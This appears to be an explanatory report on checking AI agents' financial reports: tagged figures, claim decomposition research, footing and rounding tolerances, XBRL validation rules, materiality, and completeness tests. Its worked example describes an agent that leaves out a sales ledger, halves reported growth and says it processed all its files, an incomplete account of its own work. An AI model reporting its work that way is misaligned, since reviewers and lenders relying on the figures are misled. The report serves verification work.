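Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes attaching such a record to every number a reader sees. When a language model looks up a figure in a database, it receives the figure with an identifier, and it must wrap the number in a tag containing that identifier. Before the text appears on screen, a separate display program compares the number with the stored record. The program marks matching numbers as "verified", adds a warning to mismatches, and leaves untagged numbers unmarked. Because the program adds the marks, the model cannot mark a number as verified by typing a tick itself.

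Whoever sets up the system chooses what counts as a match. The rule can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding, a change of scale such as thousands to millions, or a margin of error if the text has a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for Philippine economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, which triggered a warning because the rule required exact equality.

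The rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the source gives growth of 5.7%, a model could report 6.4% and still get the mark, since both round to 6. Rounding only the source figure would accept 6 and reject 6.4.

PCN also leaves some numbers uncovered, because it depends on the model to add the tags and doesn't yet handle calculated figures such as the 8% growth and the 40% margin. It also doesn't check the words around a number. If the agent wrote "Online revenue was 2,640" and tagged the figure with the record for West, the number would match its record and get the mark. Solatorio warns that readers may take a mark as a guarantee of the whole statement. Filling in the six fields from the sentence would expose this mistake, since the recorded figure for Online is 1,975.

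### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

The main argument for splitting is that true statements can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when evidence strongly supports two of a claim's three parts, a model that judges all three together may overlook that the evidence contradicts the third.

Splitting fixes this only if the checker combines the verdicts sensibly. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole. A majority vote would accept the whole despite the false statement about Online, because the true statements around it outnumber it, and splitting was meant to solve that problem. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, choose the strict rule, so one contradicted claim flags the whole response.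 They argue that in an audit a single false statement may invalidate an entire output.

Under the strict rule, each extra claim is another chance for the checker to wrongly reject a correct sentence. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a correct sentence that splits into eight claims has a 34% chance of failing.

Experiments on whether splitting is worthwhile have had conflicting results. *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real-world claims about numbers, reports that splitting raised its score by 31.6%, though some errors came from splitting claims too finely or not enough. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller specialised models. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, and *MiniCheck* recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025),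 splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the results worse, mainly because some questions about side issues drew the model away from the central fact. Hu, Long and Wang studied such conflicting results in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) and, according to later work by Lu and colleagues, found that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones.

Another explanation, from Lu, Ziems and colleagues in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), is that each checking model works best with claims of a particular size. They built test claims by merging single facts into pairs, then fours, and so on. One model was most confident with a single fact at a time, and another with four facts together. They then trained a system to keep splitting claims as long as this made the checker more confident.

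The system's accuracy rose only for claims from the search engine Perplexity, by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For claims from ChatGPT, confidence usually rose while accuracy usually fell, so confidence was a poor substitute for accuracy. On four-fact claims that the checker compared with retrieved evidence, the new system was right 65% of the time, while the four existing ways of splitting were right 81% to 89% of the time.

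Magomere and colleagues compared this system with other methods on six test datasets. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the two verdicts equal weight and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Lu's system, which made fewer than two claims per text, and FActScore, which made about 23, both scored 0.66. VeriScore and Magomere's own method each made about eight claims per text and scored 0.70 and 0.72. The systems that split text very finely or very coarsely therefore scored lower, but the systems also differed in other ways, including the models they used.

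### When each claim has its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that the earlier results conflicted because researchers had matched claims to evidence in different ways. They took 399 complex rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking-news events and used a language model to split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students then labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

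The researchers asked another model, Qwen3-14B, whether each whole rumour was true or false, leaving out rumours whose truth nobody had established. Given the unsplit rumour and all its articles, the model scored a macro-F1 of 0.564. The researchers then gave it the sub-claims, varying the evidence and the verdict that came with each one. The evidence was either all the articles for the whole rumour or only the sentences that the students had marked for that sub-claim. The verdict was the students', a model's or left out.

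| Verdicts supplied with the sub-claims | All the articles, repeated | Matched sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| The students' | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a smaller graph-based model | 0.442 | 0.584 |

Combining matched evidence with the students' verdicts produced a clear gain in macro-F1. Combining the same verdicts with repeated articles improved the score too little to rule out chance. Matched evidence without verdicts scored lower than leaving the rumour whole. The best result, 0.627, required people to supply the correct answer for every part, so a working system would score lower.

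The rows with predicted verdicts are closer to real use. With repeated articles, mistakes on the sub-claims pulled the final score far below that of the unsplit rumours. With matched sentences, most of that drop disappeared. Those two scores look slightly better than 0.564, but they come from a smaller test set and varied too much between runs to establish a gain. On two other collections, where only repeated evidence was available, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and made little difference on the other.

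Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a checker does less damage by abstaining than by giving a confident wrong verdict. The graph-based model labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", against 16% for Qwen3-14B. It was much worse at labelling sub-claims overall, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57, yet the final scores based on the two models' verdicts were about the same. This is consistent with their conclusion but is only indirect evidence, because the models differed in other ways. Abstaining also had a drawback, as the graph-based model detected only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen3-14B detected 31%.

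Financial reports should suit decomposition better than rumours do. It is hard to find the two sentences in a pile of news articles that bear on one sub-claim, and here people had to do it. When an agent supplies a ledger reference with each figure, the evidence is already matched to the claim. It is still unclear whether splitting would then make a strong checker more accurate, since none of these experiments used the best models of 2026. Even if accuracy doesn't improve, a reviewer who sees that claim 6 failed knows which number to correct, which they wouldn't know if the whole sentence were marked as failed.

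### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting a text also removes the connections between its statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike is violent towards his partner, Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a writer puts the outing with John first, the violence looks like a response to it, and the reader blames Amy even though every statement is still true.

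Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from such cases. They had GPT-4o-mini break each of 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes into a list of events. They shuffled each list to four degrees, then had the model write each new order as a smooth story. People examined a sample and found that at least 98% of the stories at every level of shuffling kept the original events intact.

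The researchers measured how well each checking method separated the accurate summaries from the false stories. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

| Method | How it reads the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | One atomic fact at a time | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text at once | 64.2% |
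| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | One fact at a time, then the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as one would expect, because all the facts were true. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, though still not well.

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as a remedy. It separates events from facts that don't depend on time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks each one against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source, and counts the pairs that are reversed. Four events make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives an order score of 5/6, or 0.83. DoveScore multiplies the order score by the share of events that are correct, then averages the result with the share of timeless facts that are correct, weighted by the number of events and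 facts.

The order check raised FActScore's result by about 15 points, but it beat reading the whole text by only one point and did slightly worse on the most lightly shuffled stories. The scoring may be part of the reason, because one swapped pair can reverse who caused what but lowers the order score by only a sixth in the example above, and by less in a longer text. Zheng and colleagues also note that a model wrote all the false stories, so they may not resemble false stories written by people.

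A reviewer can treat order and cause as separate claims that pass or fail like any others. In Magomere and colleagues' method, before splitting a sentence, the model has to list the relationships that its meaning depends on, such as cause, time, comparison and who said what. For the agent's sentence, the reviewer would keep claim 8 and add an easier one, that the company cut its delivery charges before Online revenue began to rise. The dated price lists and the weekly web orders are enough to check this. If orders started rising a month before the cut, the agent's explanation for that rise is wrong, even if every figure in the sentence is correct. If the cut came first, the explanation is possible, but the reviewer still has to mark claim 8 "cannot determine" unless somebody can rule out other reasons for the rise, such as a new advertising campaign or a competitor's closure.

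## Which claims show that the figures agree with one another?

Anyone with a calculator can check whether the figures in the agent's table agree with one another, even if nobody ever settles why Online revenue rose. The four revenue lines sum to 12,010, which matches the stated total. Subtracting the 7,206 cost of sales leaves 4,804, which matches the stated gross profit. Subtracting the 3,102 of operating expenses then leaves 1,702, which does not match the operating profit of 1,720 that the agent reported.

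Accountants add up line items to confirm that they equal the stated total, a check they call footing. In a longer statement, they add the lines to get subtotals and the subtotals to get totals, comparing each result with the stated figure. Someone who checked only the grand total could miss two wrong subtotals if one was too high and the other too low by the same amount.

A table whose figures are all correct can fail to add up because it leaves out a line. Suppose the company also earned $18,000 by renting out spare warehouse space, and the agent included this in operating profit without listing it. The 1,720 would then be correct, and the fault would be the missing line. Published tables often show only the largest items, so the checker should find out whether a table lists everything before deciding that a figure is wrong.

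### What a gap of 18 suggests

The gap between 1,720 and 1,702 is 18, which is divisible by 9. Gaps like this often come from swapped digits. Swapping the last two digits of a number, a and b, changes their combined value from 10a + b to 10b + a, a difference of 9 × (a − b). In 1,720 those digits are 2 and 0, so the difference is 9 × 2 = 18. Swapping neighbouring digits further to the left multiplies the gap by 10, 100 and so on, so it is still divisible by 9. This is also why casting out nines misses swapped digits.

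The checker can then look for the figure with the swapped digits. Changing gross profit to 4,822, operating expenses to 3,084 or operating profit to 1,702 would make the subtraction work. Only 1,702 has the same digits as the figure it would replace. Gross profit also agrees with the lines above it, which is another reason to suspect the operating profit.

A gap divisible by 9 suggests swapped digits but doesn't prove it. About one gap in nine is divisible by 9 by chance, and a dropped zero also produces such a gap, because 10 times a number minus the number is 9 times the number. Swapping digits is also mainly a human typing mistake. An AI agent might have copied a total that an employee had mistyped, or the 18 might have a different cause, so somebody should check the ledger before changing anything.

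Other mistakes leave different gaps. If someone adds a cost that they should have subtracted, the gap is twice the cost. If they leave out a line or count it twice, the gap equals the amount on that line. The agent's table has no line of 9 or 18, so neither explanation fits unless the line is missing from the table.

### How much rounding can explain

A gap of 18 is far too large to come from rounding. Suppose a table has n lines and the company rounds each to the nearest multiple of u. Rounding changes each line by at most u/2, so it changes their sum by at most n × u/2. The company also rounds the true total, which can change it by up to another u/2. The sum of the rounded lines can therefore differ from the rounded total by at most (n + 1)u/2.

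The limit for the four revenue lines is 2.5, so their tolerance is 2. For example, four lines of 10.4 each round to 10 and add up to 40, but their true total of 41.6 rounds to 42, which leaves a gap of 2. Operating profit comes from two figures, so its limit is 1.5 and its tolerance is 1.

The formula gives the worst case, in which nearly all the lines round in the same direction. If the rounding errors are random, the sum of four rounded lines matches the rounded total about 60% of the time, is off by 1 about 40% of the time, and is off by 2 in only 1 of 192 tables. A gap of 2 is within the tolerance, but a reviewer with the ledger open may still want to look into it.

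In long tables, the worst-case formula allows too large a gap. With 20 lines, it allows a gap of 10, although rounding usually produces a gap of 2 or less and would produce a gap of 8 in fewer than one in ten million tables. The checker can avoid this problem by checking each subtotal separately. If the unrounded figures are available, the checker can do better still by adding those and rounding only the result, which should then match the stated total exactly.

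### Ranges instead of a fixed tolerance

Many companies must file their accounts in XBRL, and the tag on each figure can record how precisely the company rounded it. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) describes how a program should use that information to check sums. XBRL International, which maintains the format, finalised the specification in February 2023. Ramanan and Warren, who edited its guide to adopting the specification, explain that the older method ignored rounding and so raised false warnings about correct accounts.

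Under the new method, the program replaces each figure with the range of values it could have been rounded from. For example, a figure of 5,000, rounded to the nearest thousand, could have been anything from 4,500 to 5,500. The program adds the lower ends of the ranges to get the lowest possible sum, and the upper ends to get the highest. As XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* explains, the figures are consistent if the range between these two sums overlaps the range for the reported total.

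For the agent's operating profit, in thousands of dollars:

| Figure | Reported | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 4,804 | 4,803.5 | 4,804.5 |
| Operating expenses | 3,102 | 3,101.5 | 3,102.5 |
| Gross profit less operating expenses | 1,702 | 1,701 | 1,703 |
| Operating profit | 1,720 | 1,719.5 | 1,720.5 |

The lowest result is the lowest gross profit minus the highest expenses, and the highest result is the highest gross profit minus the lowest expenses. The last two ranges don't overlap, so the claim fails.

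This gives the same answer as the formula when every figure has the same rounding, but it is more useful when a table mixes figures in thousands with figures in millions. It also works for companies that cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, as long as the program is set to the method they use. A truncated 5,000 could have been anything from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000.

The specification also covers figures that appear more than once. Suppose a filing gives the same amount as 5,000 to the nearest thousand and as 5,500 to the nearest hundred. These figures are consistent because any value between 5,450 and 5,500 fits both, and the program uses that narrower range in its sums. If no value fitted both, the program would report an error. The older method skipped repeated figures, so it could miss a sum that was wrong.

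Ramanan and Warren warn that the new method can still raise false alarms when a filing contains only some of the parts of a total. It also compares only different accounting concepts, such as revenue and cost of sales, within one period, so it can't add quarters to get a year or regions to get a company total. The agent's four revenue lines are all the same concept for different parts of the business, so this method would not check whether they sum to 12,010.

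### Claims that connect the statements

The balance sheet and the cash flow statement add more claims, because some figures appear in two statements and others carry over from one period to the next. Two of the claims involve equity, the owners' stake, which equals what the company owns minus what it owes. Retained earnings are the part of equity that comes from profits the company has kept. Dividends are profits it has paid out to shareholders.

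| Claim | Formula | When an honest report breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances | Assets = liabilities + equity | The company lists some items under neither heading |
| Net income agrees | Net income on the income statement = net income on the cash flow statement | The statements cover different periods, or only one includes outside owners' share of the profit |
| The change in cash adds up | Closing cash − opening cash = cash from operations + investing + financing | Exchange rates changed the value of foreign cash |
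| Closing cash agrees | Closing cash on the cash flow statement = cash on the balance sheet | The balance sheet lists restricted cash separately |
| Balances carry over | This year's opening balance = last year's closing balance | The company has restated last year's figures or adopted a new accounting rule |
| Retained earnings roll forward | Closing = opening + net income − dividends | The company charged a share buyback to retained earnings, or restated the opening balance |

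The first formula does not hold as written for some US companies, which have a third category called temporary equity, mainly shares that their holders can make the company buy back. The automated rule in XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) includes temporary equity in the sum, along with noncontrolling interests, which are the stakes that outside owners hold in the company's subsidiaries. A checker who looks only for lines labelled "liabilities" and "equity" may leave out one or both.

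Net income figures often disagree because they cover different periods. In a US company's second-quarter report, the income statement gives figures for both the quarter and the half-year, but the cash flow statement covers only the half-year. The net income at the top of the cash flow statement should therefore match the income statement's half-year column.

Restricted cash is money a company owns but can't spend freely, such as a deposit a lawyer holds until a sale closes. Suppose a company has $640,000 in its ordinary accounts and $60,000 with a lawyer. Under US rules, its cash flow statement ends at $700,000, while the cash line on its balance sheet may show only $640,000. So the claim should be that cash plus restricted cash on the balance sheet equals the closing figure on the cash flow statement.

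If a company starts the year with $5.6 million in retained earnings, earns $1.25 million and pays $400,000 in dividends, it should end with $6.45 million. If it also buys back and cancels some of its own shares, and charges $200,000 of the cost to retained earnings, the correct closing figure is $6.25 million. The simple formula of opening balance plus earnings minus dividends is then off by $200,000. If the company keeps the shares instead of cancelling them, it usually records their cost on a separate line called treasury stock, and the formula holds.

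A checker who knows about an exception like this should add it to the formula rather than raise the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to $200,000 would allow for the buyback, but it would also let through any error of up to $200,000. Adding the buyback to the formula keeps the check exact and gives the checker one more figure to trace to its source.

Agreement between two figures means little when one was calculated from the other. If an agent works out equity by subtracting liabilities from assets, the balance sheet will always balance, even if the asset figure is wrong. The roll-forward of retained earnings is then a better check, because it starts from last year's published figure. For the invented report, the verdict on all six claims is "cannot determine" for now, because the agent's draft stops at operating profit and doesn't include the other two statements.

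### Automated rules for company filings

Companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, can run many of these checks automatically. The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, the organisation that supports the format in the United States, publishes free rules that companies can use before they file. It had approved 202 of them by October 2026, according to XBRL US's *The latest on Using XBRL Data* (2026). Many of the rules test whether a company has picked the right tag rather than whether its arithmetic is correct, for example by looking for tags that belong to an old accounting standard.

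XBRL US's rule *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) tests whether the totals in the main statements match their parts. It lists four reasons why they may not. Two are legitimate. The filing may give only some of the figures for an earlier period, or it may split a line by region or another category. The other two are errors, either in the list of items that make up the total or in the statement itself. To avoid false alarms in the legitimate cases, the rule checks only the current period and only statements without such splits.

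In the rule's sample error message, a company reports operating cash flow of $16,373,000, but the items in that total add up to $117,309,000, a difference of $100,936,000. One of the items is $50,368,000 that the company paid out to make mortgage loans. The program appears to have added this payment instead of subtracting it, which would create an error of twice the payment, or $100,736,000. Correcting the sign would still leave the statement off by $200,000.

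A rule from XBRL US (2019) covers the sums across periods that *Calculations 1.1* leaves out. It tests, for instance, whether the first two quarters add up to the half-year. In its sample message, four quarters sum to 266,000 but the annual figure is −266,000, so the difference is twice the size of the annual figure. The rule allows a difference of two rounding units of the least precise figure. That matches the rounding formula for four quarters, but for two quarters it is one unit more than rounding can produce.

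*SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* (XBRL US, 2016) provides some evidence that companies benefit from the rules. It compares the first quarter of 2016, when the first rules came into use, with the same quarter a year earlier. Errors of the kinds the rules cover fell by 64%. The comparison has no control group, so some of the fall may have other causes, and the result doesn't show what happened to errors the rules don't cover.

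### Growth rates, units, signs and periods

Commentary about the figures needs the same treatment. To check the agent's "8% growth", the reviewer divides 12,010 by last year's 11,120 and gets 1.080, a rise of 8.0%. A stricter check uses ranges, as does the automated rule in XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), which recomputes percentages and per-share figures. Both revenue figures are rounded to whole thousands, so the true growth rate is between 7.99% and 8.01%. "8%" can stand for anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, so the claim passes, but "8.1%" would fail.

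The claim should also specify which figure the checker divides by. The increase of 890 is 8.0% of last year's revenue but 7.4% of this year's. A margin that rises from 40% to 42% has gone up by two percentage points, or by 5%, so it is wrong to write that it "rose 2%". When last year's figure was a loss, a growth rate has no useful meaning, and the reviewer should ask the agent for the two amounts instead.

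Units deserve a separate check because AI models have often got them wrong. Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, describes a study in which four academics had AI extract figures from 5,000 annual reports. The error rate was 18.2% for plain text, 15.8% for web pages and 9.2% for XBRL. The AI rarely invented figures. More often, it took the wrong number, confused one line item with another or misread the scale, for instance by treating thousands as millions. According to an account of the research from XBRL US (2025), scale errors made up about half of the total. XBRL, which gives amounts in plain dollars, almost eliminated them. The study used older models, so today's error rates may be lower, but the kinds of error are still a good guide to which claims to write.

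Footing can find a scale error in one line, but not one that affects the whole table. If the agent had wrongly labelled every figure "millions of dollars", the lines would still sum to the total, and the growth rate would be the same if last year's figure had the same label. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare at least one amount with an outside source. For the invented report, last year's published accounts would show revenue of about $11 million, not $11 billion. These checks also can't show that the agent has left out a whole ledger, because the remaining sales still add up.

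When there is no exact figure to check against, a rough limit can catch the worst mistakes. The rule in XBRL US's *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024) flags any larger listed company whose balance sheet has no figure above $1 million. A second rule, in XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules*, flags percentages with a stored value above 10. XBRL stores 8% as 0.08, so this rule would catch a 40% margin entered as 40 but miss 8% growth entered as 8, which means 800%.

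The correct sign depends on where a figure appears. In an example from XBRL US, treasury stock is positive on the balance sheet but negative in the statement that shows changes in equity. A claim that the two figures are equal would fail in a correct report, so the claim should be that one is the negative of the other. Some figures are nearly always positive but can correctly be negative. For example, the cost of leasing a building can be negative if the company sublets it for more than it pays, so the XBRL US rule flags a negative lease cost only when the company reports no income from subletting. In commentary, "a decrease of −3%" could mean a fall or a rise, and the reviewer needs the two amounts being compared to tell which.

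A claim about periods should give the dates, because the label "for the quarter" would still look right if the agent took North's half-year revenue by mistake. The reviewer can compare the figure with revenue for a longer period, since sales for three months shouldn't normally exceed sales for the six months that include them. This test is weak because it can miss a figure that covers the wrong three months. Matching the claim's dates to those in the ledger entries is more reliable.

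Finally, the same figure may appear in the table, the commentary and a chart. Checking that these match, which accountants call a tie-out, has to allow for rounding, as when the agent writes 12,010 thousand as "$12.0 million". A tie-out can't catch a mistake in the original, so a wrong operating profit of 1,720 would pass if it appeared in both the table and a summary. Whoever corrects it also has to update everything that depends on it, including the operating margin, which would fall from 14.3% to 14.2%.

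### When does a discrepancy matter?

A check passes if the error is within the tolerance, but whether the error matters to someone relying on the report is a separate question, which accountants call materiality. The operating profit is $18,000 too high, which is well outside the $1,000 tolerance but only about 1.1% of the correct figure.

Some companies and auditors used to treat errors of less than 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were especially serious, such as senior managers stealing money. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects this. In its example, a company and its auditor accept errors that overstate net income by 4% because no item is off by more than 5%. The SEC's staff allow 5% as a first step but object to relying on any percentage alone. An error is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person relying on the accounts, and that depends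 on the circumstances as well as the size of the error. The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a formal rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts who discussed the bulletin around its 25th anniversary saw no need to change it.

The staff list cases where a small error may matter. It might turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend or conceal that the company missed analysts' forecasts. It might also trigger a bonus for managers or make the company appear to meet the terms of a loan. Suppose the invented company's bank requires a quarterly operating profit of at least $1,710,000. The agent's figure of $1,720,000 meets that condition and the correct figure of $1,702,000 doesn't, so an error of 1.1% would hide a breach of the loan agreement.

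Errors can also offset each other. The staff want companies and auditors to consider each error separately, then all of them together. If a company overstates both revenue and operating expenses by $600,000, its operating profit is still correct. But if the revenue error is material, the statements are misleading, and a reviewer who looked only at the effect on profit would miss this.

A reviewer shouldn't use a materiality threshold as the tolerance. A threshold of five per cent of the correct operating profit would be about $85,000, so the $18,000 error would pass and nobody would compare it with the terms of the loan. It is better to set the tolerance at the largest difference that rounding can explain, record every failure, and then decide which failures matter.

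That decision takes judgement, and the US body that sets accounting standards has declined to reduce it to a formula. Parts of it can still be written as checkable claims, such as "the corrected operating profit meets the bank's minimum" or "the correction doesn't change anyone's bonus". Some errors aren't worth much debate because they are easy to fix. Once someone has confirmed the right figure in the ledger, changing 1,720 to 1,702 takes a few seconds. US law also requires companies to keep reasonably accurate books, and the SEC's staff think leaving even a small error in place is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it costs little.

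## Which claims show that no data source was left out?

Changing the operating profit from 1,720 to 1,702 makes the agent's table add up, but the revenue in it is still $890,000 too low. The agent loaded only four of the company's five sales ledgers, leaving out Services, which records repair and maintenance contracts. Each ledger has one file per month, so the agent read 12 of the quarter's 15 files. In thousands of dollars, total revenue was 12,900, not 12,010.

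None of the arithmetic checks reveal the missing ledger, because the figures from the other four agree with one another. The "8% growth" also passed its check, but it compared a total without Services to last year's 11,120, which included Services. The true total of 12,900 is 16.0% above last year's, so the agent reported half the real growth. The effect on profit is unclear until someone checks whether the 7,206 cost of sales already includes the repair work. If it does, and the other expenses are right, operating profit was 2,592 and the company easily met its bank's minimum of 1,710.

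Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because an omission leaves nothing to inspect. A reviewer can trace the North figure of 4,210 to its source, but the table has no Services figure to trace. The table also doesn't show how many ledgers the company has. A completeness claim therefore needs a reference from outside the output. The agent's statement "I processed all 12 files" could be true even though it left out three other files.

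### Comparing the sources read with the sources that exist

The simplest check is to compare the finance department's list of ledgers with the agent's log of opened files. The list has five ledgers for each of three months, which makes 15 files. The log shows 12, and the three missing files are all from Services. The reviewer should match the names rather than just count the entries, because if the agent had opened the three North files twice, the log would have 15 entries and the count would match even though the Services files were missing.

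Someone other than the agent should supply the list. Agents often find files by searching an index, so they miss files that aren't in it. *OGDA* (2026) describes a data agent that searches a structured catalogue of files. In one reported case, the catalogue didn't cover a file the agent needed. The agent's searches found nothing, and it took four steps to locate the file by listing the storage area directly. Even a full listing would miss Services if the repair team kept its records on a separate system.

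In one case from *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, the agent left two required sources out of its plan, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. The missing 23% differed from the rest, which made everything it calculated afterwards unreliable.

### Record counts, control totals and hash totals

A file name in the log shows that the agent opened the file, but not that it read all of it. If the accounting system lists 2,316 invoices in the West ledger but the agent loaded exactly 2,000, the round number suggests that some software limit cut the file short.

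A control total does the same for amounts. It is an independently known sum that the processed data must equal if nothing was lost or added. The company's general ledger, which combines revenue from every part of the business, shows 12,900 for the quarter. The agent's total is 890 lower, and rounding could explain a gap of at most 2. The check doesn't identify the missing ledger, but a reviewer can find it quickly by looking for 890 in revenue.

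If an employee had calculated the control total by adding the four ledgers in the agent's folder, the total would have been 12,010 and the check would have passed.

Counts and control totals can also miss an omission if a duplicate offsets it. Suppose a file holds four invoices, and the agent skips one and loads another twice:

| Invoice number | Amount ($) | Times loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 500 | 1 |
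| 1042 | 300 | 0 |
| 1043 | 300 | 2 |
| 1044 | 700 | 1 |

The agent has loaded four records worth $1,800, which matches the file's record count and dollar total. But the invoice numbers should sum to 4,170, and the agent's sum to 4,171, which shows a mistake. A sum like this, which is useful only for comparison, is called a hash total.

Errors can cancel in a hash total too. If the agent had loaded 1042 and 1043 twice each and skipped the other two, the invoice numbers would again sum to 4,170. The amounts would come to $1,200, so the control total would reveal the error. When the checker has the full list of invoice numbers, a program can compare it with the loaded invoices and list each missing or repeated one. Hash totals are most useful when the source system supplies only summary figures with each file.

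### Gaps, cut-off dates and exclusions

Companies usually number their invoices in order, so a checker can use the numbering as a reference. If South's invoices run from 7001 to 7400 and the agent loaded all but 7113 and 7290, the checker knows to ask about those two. They may have been cancelled, in which case the agent was right to leave them out. This check can't detect invoices missing from the end of the sequence unless the checker knows the last number. It also can't show that the Services ledger was left out if that ledger has its own numbering.

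Omissions also tend to occur at the edges of a period. Suppose a $14,000 order left the warehouse on the last afternoon of the quarter and was invoiced two days later. The company dates sales by when the goods leave, so an agent that went by invoice date would miss this one. To test the cut-off, the checker takes the delivery notes from a few days either side of the quarter's end and checks whether each sale is in the right period. The later notes are needed because the agent could also have included sales that belong to the next quarter.

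An agent will leave out some records deliberately, and it should list them with its reasons. Suppose the Online ledger has 5,240 orders, of which the agent used 5,112 and excluded 128 (90 cancelled orders, 31 test orders and 7 duplicates). The claim to check is that the orders used and excluded add up to the orders received. If the agent had used only 5,102, ten orders would be unaccounted for. The reasons are worth reading too, since someone in the sales team may recognise a "test order" as a real one.

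A list of exclusions covers only what the agent knew about, so Services wouldn't be on it. To catch such omissions, the reviewer can require that every ledger on the finance department's list appear in either the files read or the exclusions.

### Tracing and vouching

In auditing, vouching means working back from the report to its sources, and tracing means working forward from the sources to the report. Vouching can expose invented or overstated sales, but only tracing can find omitted ones. A reviewer could vouch every dollar of the 12,010 without learning that Services exists. Under the PCAOB standard, the relevance of audit evidence therefore depends partly on whether the test is designed to find understatement or overstatement.

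Splitting a draft into claims and checking each against its source is a form of vouching, because every claim comes from the draft. Tracing has to start from something other than the draft. Last year's report is a good starting point if it lists revenue by ledger, because the reviewer can look for each of that report's lines in the new table.

The starting point determines what tracing can find. Delivery notes from the warehouse wouldn't lead to Services, because a repair visit doesn't produce one, but customer payments in the bank account would. If 7% of those payments are for repairs, a random sample of 20 has a 77% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 40 has about a 95% chance. Comparing the lists of ledgers finds the omission every time and takes less work, so tracing a sample makes more sense when nobody has a reliable list or when individual sales may be missing.

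### What audit rules require

The PCAOB requires auditors to test company-produced data for accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over the data, including the relevant controls in the company's computer systems. The auditor must also decide whether the data are precise and detailed enough for the purpose. For example, a quarterly total for West can't be used to test cut-off, because that test needs the dates of individual sales.

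A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from outside and then gave to the auditor, such as a payment processor's file of web sales. The auditor must understand where the file came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the file or test the controls meant to prevent that. Deleting a month of sales before forwarding the file would count as modifying it, even if every remaining row was genuine.

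The paragraph is part of a set of amendments to *AS 1105* and related standards. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that report by calendar year, the first audit covered is the one for 2026. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the earlier standards didn't specify what auditors should do about this kind of electronic information.

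According to the notice, the amendments deal with software for analysing data and not with matters specific to artificial intelligence, but they can still sensibly be applied to AI agents. A revenue table drafted by a company's agent is presumably information produced by the company, so an auditor who relies on it would have to test its completeness as with any other such information. If the agent converted the processor's file into a spreadsheet, the auditor would also want to know whether any rows were lost.

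### Estimating what two searches missed

Some tasks have no master list. Suppose a company wants to find every contract that lets a customer cancel early, and its contracts are scattered across many folders. Nobody knows how many there are, so there is no control total.

A reviewer can estimate the number by having two people or systems search independently. Suppose one search finds 40 contracts, the other finds 36, and 32 appear in both. Together they have found 44 different contracts. The search that found 40 picked up 32 of the other's 36, or eight-ninths. If it also found eight-ninths of all the contracts that exist, the total is 40 ÷ 8/9, which is 45. The general formula is:

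estimated total = (found by one search × found by the other) ÷ found by both

The estimate here is 40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45, so about one contract is still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about two. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

The estimate assumes that a contract found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two runs of the same AI model are likely to break this assumption because they tend to find the same easy items and miss the same hard ones. Suppose there are really 60 contracts, but 15 are scanned images that neither run can read. Both runs search only the other 45, so they could easily produce the same counts of 40, 36 and 32. The estimate would again be 45, and the large overlap would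 make the search look nearly complete even though a quarter of the contracts were missing.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) provides some evidence that different search methods can miss the same papers. It tests whether AI systems can find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. A standard search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of those papers. AI agents that ran their own follow-up searches found almost none of the remaining 30%.

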